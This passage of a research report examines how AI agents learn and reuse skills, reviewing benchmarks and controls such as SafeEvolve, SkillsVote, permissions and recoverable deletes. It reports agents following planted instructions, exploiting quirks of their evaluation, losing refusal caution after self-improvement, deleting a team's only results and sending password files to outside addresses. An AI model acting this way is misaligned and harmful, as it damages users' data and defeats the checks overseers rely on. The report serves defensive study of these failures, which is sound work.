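In several of these comparisons, including Badhe and Tiwari's, the same researchers chose the attacks and designed the defence. Liu, Hui and colleagues wrote their guard skill from the list of attack types in their own benchmark. A defence built this way should do well on the attacks its designers had in mind. The guardian had a fairer test because its attacks came from an existing benchmark, but they were fixed before the guardian existed, so they could not have been designed to get past it.

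A real attacker can observe a defence and change the attack. In Skill-Inject, moving an instruction within the file was enough to raise the attack success rate for several models, and Schmotz and colleagues expect attackers who tailor their text to one agent to do considerably better. The attack success rates measured with a defence switched on are therefore closer to a best case for the defender.

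Language models also did much of the scoring. In OpenSkillRisk, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini judged every run, including its own. The researchers report that other judges largely agreed with it. They had also used it as the trial agent when adjusting the tasks, which may have made the tasks unusually hard for that model.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) notes that Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspected code that an attacker had added to a skill and rejected actions unrelated to the user's task. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a general test of prompt injection that did not involve skills. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

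Such scores transfer poorly from one setting to another. In the same test, single attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. But when Anthropic tested that model as a browser agent without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, VentureBeat reports, citing the company's documentation. Adding the safeguards reduced the browser rate to 0.5%.

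## Skills that were learned wrongly

An agent that learns procedures from its own runs can draw the wrong lesson from a real success, save it as a skill and later apply it where it does damage, even without an attacker. A cautious model may see nothing hostile in that skill.

### Four faults in learning

An applicability condition can be too wide, so that the agent uses a sound procedure where it doesn't fit. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed an agent that had to remove personal details from a customer database. It wrote a reusable tool with a fixed list of details to remove, such as names and phone numbers, and later used the tool on medical records. The tool left ages and postal codes in place, which can be enough to identify a patient. The invented disk-cleaning skill has the same fault, since it treats a production machine like a test machine.

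A step can also exploit a quirk of the training setting. Suppose the check that scored the disk-cleaning runs had measured only the free space on the main disk. The agent might have learned to move files to a second disk, which passes the check until the second disk is full. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes this risk for agents that store their highly rated runs, where behaviour that worked under particular evaluation conditions may become a general strategy.

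Distillation, in which a model condenses an agent's runs into a skill, can drop a safety check. An agent might list all open files before each deletion in its early runs and never find one in use, so the listing looks like wasted effort to the model. Trace2Skill's merging step, for example, favours lessons that recur across runs, so a precaution that mattered in only one run out of 200 could look like a one-off fix.

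Finally, a skill's assumption can go out of date, as when a team starts saving results in a folder that used to hold only scratch files. Badhe and colleagues point out that agents' routines depend on tools, interfaces and company conventions that change faster than developers can retrain a model. A skill kept in a file is easy to correct, but someone has to notice that it needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues therefore include a stage in a skill's life for detecting such drift and retiring outdated skills.

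A check before admission could in principle catch a condition that is too wide or a missing precaution, if it included a situation that the training runs lacked. To catch an exploited quirk, the tester needs a better measure of success than the one used in training. No check at admission can catch an assumption that becomes false only later.

### Whether self-written skills help

The best-known figures on skills that agents write for themselves come from the benchmark *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each task has an instruction, a container, a set of skills prepared by people and a script that tests the result. Agents attempt the task with and without the skills. Jiang and colleagues report that, in the February 2026 version, the prepared skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3.

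A newer version has 87 tasks in eight fields and covers 18 combinations of model and agent product, with three runs per task and condition. The prepared skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Three of the combinations also attempted the tasks with skills they had written themselves:

| Agent and model | Change with prepared skills | Change with self-written skills |
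|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The benchmark changed between versions, so the larger losses don't show that agents have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared a recent set of 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found that only 79 were in both, some with altered instructions or skills.

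The agents also wrote these skills before attempting the task, so the skills record what the model already believed about such tasks. Strictly speaking, a learned skill records what happened in earlier runs. Some of the loss arose because the agent never opened the skills it had written, or because writing them interfered with solving the task. Only the remaining cause, skills with confidently wrong content, resembles the faults described above.

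Prepared skills can also lower performance. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, and Li, Liu and colleagues trace the losses they examined to skills that prescribe a single "correct" procedure without limits on when to use it. This is a mild case of an overly wide applicability condition. The evidence is thin, because even the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to only four of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance may explain some of the 13 drops.

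SkillsBench measures usefulness, not safety. As in the benchmark test by Shang and colleagues, a destructive skill lowers the score only if the damage makes the task fail.

### Measurements of safety

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for harm that emerges as an agent improves itself. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs, in which nobody had planted anything malicious, and distilled strategies from them. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests in which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

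The comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding more text about coding to the context. It also tests only one kind of safety, the agent's willingness to help a malicious user. Still, an agent that loses this caution while learning to fix bugs is a good example of a dropped check. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

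A second experiment let a group of cooperating model calls improve its own workflow for coding tasks. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step could pick a detailed, working answer to a harmful request over a harmless imitation. Someone reviewing the text of the workflow would have had no reason to object.

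The study also tested whether a record of success misleads agents, using 40 invented case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. One history led a medical agent to suggest deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models made no unsafe choices without the histories, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past success ahead of the user's interests in more than 60% of cases when given them. Because the histories were written to mislead, the rates measure how readily models follow a bad precedent, not how often one arises.

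In a simulation where the precedents arose on their own, a customer-service agent stayed safe for most of 60 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe. It had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. A demotion rule that waits for gradual decline would not have triggered before the change.

The experiment closest to learned skills tested tools that agents wrote and then reused. Each of its 25 cases had two tasks. For example, an agent would first write a tool to unpack an archive file, then have to unpack an archive that might contain a file path crafted to overwrite something outside the target folder. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% the saved tool was vulnerable, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The main results don't include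 agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they don't show how much of the danger came from reuse. Nobody had interfered with the learning, but the second task had to contain a hazard to expose the flaw.

### Harm that carries over into ordinary work

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful steps from the run where an agent learned them to later, innocent tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, in another session, a user asks only for the standard setup on a fresh copy of a project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the files to an outside address.

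The benchmark contains 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of malicious and harmless tasks alternate, and the agent updates its skills after each block. Three harmless tasks then follow in a new session that keeps only the skill library. The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agent products and six ways of learning skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19 and did harm there in 15. Learning raised the completion rate of harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a company that compared only productivity could easily have chosen a dangerous method.

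An attacker writes nine of the tasks in these sequences, so the researchers also ran a test with the malicious blocks replaced by harmless ones. The average share of new-session tasks with harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which suggests that most of the harm came from the malicious tasks. But a separate test of two combinations found harm in 16.0% of new-session tasks with no malicious tasks beforehand. Either those two combinations account for almost all the harm in the wider test, or the two tests measured different things. The rate of harm without an attacker is therefore uncertain, even within this one benchmark.

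Mao and colleagues also built a control, SafeEvolve. One model reads each new skill along with its history and marks unsafe passages. A second may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but may not add text. If a later task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts this against every skill the agent retrieved for it, and retires a skill that collects too much evidence against it. The table gives averages for two learning methods on OpenClaw, after malicious tasks:

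| Control | New-session tasks with harm | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same process, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with extra protection for useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Surprisingly, managing skills for usefulness alone (the second row) removed more than half of the harm and improved the work, so many of the unsafe skills were probably poor skills as well. The disk-cleaning skill would survive such a filter because it is useful on nearly every machine. SafeEvolve's reader would find no unsafe passage in it either, and the count of harmful outcomes would rise only after something recognised the lost results as harm.

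Learned skills can also make an agent easier to attack. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that personal agents became more vulnerable to planted instructions as they learned. It distinguishes skills that tell the agent to carry out instructions found in outside content from skills that first require the user's authorisation. The first kind lacks the check that protects against prompt injection.

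### What SkillsVote admits

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, names accumulation without verification as the core problem of growing skill libraries. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, propose rules for deciding which lessons enter a library. Their system splits each run into subtasks with one objective, one source of evidence about the outcome and at most one relevant skill. It then applies three rules:

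1. A subtask can change the library only if it succeeded and the agent discovered something reusable. Failures and uncertain outcomes serve only for diagnosis.
2. Discoveries that support the same change are merged into one proposal, so repetition strengthens an edit instead of creating duplicates.
3. If the discovery extends a skill that guided the run, the system makes the smallest justified edit, which may tighten the skill's prerequisites. An independent discovery becomes a new skill, and the system skips weak or redundant evidence.

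The researchers tested the rules on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 software repairs. Each library started empty and grew as the agent worked. For comparison, another method turned finished runs into skills without deciding what had caused each success. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark and model | No skills | SkillsVote | Skills without these rules |
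|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 52.8 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 |

SkillsVote improved all six results, but by at most 2.7 points. Each SWE-Bench Pro task ran only once, so chance could account for part of such small differences. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 40.7% to 34.0% with SkillsVote. A fixed library learned from a related set of tasks worked better, raising GPT-5.2's overall Terminal-Bench score by 7.8 points. The rules seem most valuable as protection against bad lessons, since learning without them made GPT-5.5 worse on both benchmarks.

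None of these figures measures safety, and the first rule is weak here because a run that reaches its goal by unsafe means still counts as a success. Mao and colleagues, who included SkillsVote among their learning methods, found harm in 18.7% of new-session tasks in Claude Code with SkillsVote and in none without learning. In OpenClaw the rates were 2.7% and 1.3%, a difference of one task in 75.

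The same rule would handle the disk-cleaning skill badly. The run that deletes the team's results frees enough space, so the system records a success. Even if the team complains and somebody marks the run as a failure, the rule doesn't allow an edit based on that failure alone. The skill would gain the missing precondition only after a later run succeeds by checking what the files are for. A sensible exception would let the system tighten a skill's conditions as soon as a loss is confirmed, because a tighter condition can at worst make the skill less useful.

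### The disk-cleaning skill against every control

The disk-cleaning skill has run thirty times on test machines without a problem before it reaches the production machine, where the temporary folder holds the only copy of a team's results.

| Control | What it does here | Does it save the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and model review | Finds an ordinary clean-up script that matches its description | No |
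| Signature | Confirms that nobody has altered the skill | No |
| Trial run | Observes only the declared deletions | Only if the trial includes valuable files |
| Manifest and permission scope | Allows deletion in the folder, as accurately declared | Only if the scope excludes production machines |
| Test for over-privilege | Finds the deletion authorised and necessary | No |
| Promotion after clean runs | Removes the approval prompt | No, and it makes the loss more likely |
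| Demotion after a violation | Starts once somebody reports the loss | No, but it may save other teams' files |
| Sandbox around the folder | Keeps the skill away from the rest of the machine | No |
| Transaction buffer | Leaves deletions out, because they count as irreversible | No |
| Recoverable delete | Moves the files to a holding area | Yes, if someone misses them in time |
| Narrower folder | Limits the skill to files known to be disposable | Yes |
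| Approval by someone who knows the machine | Shows that person the file names | Usually |

The scanner, the signature and the test for over-privilege look for hostility, tampering and excess, and the skill has none of these.

A recoverable delete is the most dependable of the remaining controls, since nobody has to foresee the mistake or recognise it at the time. The host program moves the files to another disk and erases them later. If the skill removes 20 GB a day and the company keeps the files for 30 days, the second disk needs about 600 GB. Who is protected depends on how long the files are kept. A team that opens its results every week will notice the loss in time, but one that needs them for a quarterly report may not. If the host program treats the move as reversible, it may also stop requiring approval, and the files are then erased after 30 days without anyone having reviewed the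 deletion.

The company could prevent the loss by creating a subfolder for the files that its test runs produce and giving the skill access only to that subfolder. On a machine where other programs fill the parent folder, the skill would then free less space and would have to report that it couldn't finish the job, which would bring in a person at the right moment. The protection lasts only as long as nobody saves anything valuable in the subfolder.

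Approval works if the request reaches someone who would recognise the file names, such as a member of the team that saved the results. The host program could send the request to the files' owner and list the largest files first. Waiting for an answer causes delay, though, and if the disk fills up at three in the morning, refusing the deletion by default keeps the results but may stop the production service. A company could use a recoverable delete for such emergencies and ask the owner when there is time.

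### What a permission can distinguish

The example suggests a general point: permissions limit which actions are possible, not whether a permitted action is right. The point can be made precise. Let φ(a) be everything the host program knows about an action a, such as the tool, the folder, the file's age and the machine. A permission policy f uses these facts to allow the action, refuse it or ask. If a is a right action, b is a wrong one and

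φ(a) = φ(b), then f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)).

The results and the scratch files are both eight days old and in the temporary folder. If the host program can check only a file's age and location, no rule can protect the results and still delete the scratch files without asking.

Permissions often do stop wrong actions. A scope that names the test machines would have saved the results, although nobody had judged this particular deletion, because it uses a fact that differs between the two cases. Adding the file's owner to φ would separate more right cases from wrong ones, and so would adding a record of which files have a backup. The general point is therefore too strong if it means that permissions can't help with mistakes. They can help whenever the host program can observe the difference between right and wrong and somebody has thought to include it.

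Even a permission that can't tell the two actions apart is worth having. If a share q of n runs goes wrong and each wrong run costs L on average, then

expected loss = n · q · L.

Better learning and testing reduce q, while a permission scope or sandbox reduces L, even if nobody finds out that q is above zero. This protection matters most for mis-generalised skills, because their errors look like successes. On the production machine, the sandbox also protects folders that a later edit of the skill might otherwise reach.

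A small limit on the size of each action helps if someone reviews the results before the next run, but otherwise it only slows the damage. The manifest for the disk-cleaning skill allows up to 500 deletions per run, enough to remove all 200 of the team's files at once. With a limit of 50, the skill would need four runs to delete them, which would take only hours at twenty runs a day.

It is still unclear how much such limits reduce accidental harm. Pan and colleagues include accidents caused by benign skills among the threats SkillGuard should handle, and they class file deletion as dangerous, but they measured SkillGuard's safety only against deliberate attacks.

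### Unfamiliar tests and stated preconditions

Permissions can't improve the judgement built into a skill, so a company also needs to test the limits of what the agent learned. These tests could follow the two-task cases of Shao and colleagues. In one case, the agent first deletes unnecessary old files from a software project before its release. It must then shrink a project folder on ancient manuscripts by deleting only files that are easy to regenerate. The tasks sound alike, but an old file in the second folder may be an irreplaceable scan of a manuscript.

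A tester can use this pattern without suspecting a particular skill. They could test every skill that deletes files against the same standard set: a folder with a file in use, a file that belongs to someone else, a file with no backup and a folder whose purpose has recently changed. Changing one condition at a time keeps the work manageable, because ten yes-or-no conditions need only ten extra tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. However, single changes miss harm that arises only when two conditions change together. The tests must also check what happened to the valuable files, not just the free space.

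Explicit preconditions apply the same knowledge while the skill runs. Badhe and colleagues define a skill to include the conditions its environment must meet, separlate from the trigger that activates it. Li, Liu and colleagues propose that the SKILL.md header state where a procedure applies and give a simpler fallback. *SafeEvolve* (2026), a different system from the one Mao and colleagues built, instructs the model that updates its skill library to specify each skill's scope, its trigger conditions and a safe way to recover.

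Preconditions written as prose depend on the model to read and respect them, and they make the skill longer. In SkillsBench, skills of compact or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 points, but comprehensive ones by only 0.7. It would be safer to give the host program a short list that it can check itself:

```yaml
preconditions:
  machine_group: test
  file_owner: build-agent
  files_in_use: false
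review_after_days: 90
```

The first two lines narrow the applicability condition, and the third restores a check that distillation might have dropped. The review date makes somebody ask every three months whether the folder still holds only scratch files, although losses could continue for up to 90 days before a review. The list doesn't address quirks of the training setting, because fixing those requires a better test of success.

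An agent could draft such a list by recording whatever stayed constant across its training runs. But the list would also include irrelevant facts, such as the operating system version, so the skill would stop for approval after every update. Somebody would have to remove those conditions and, under pressure to reduce interruptions, might also remove the one on file ownership.
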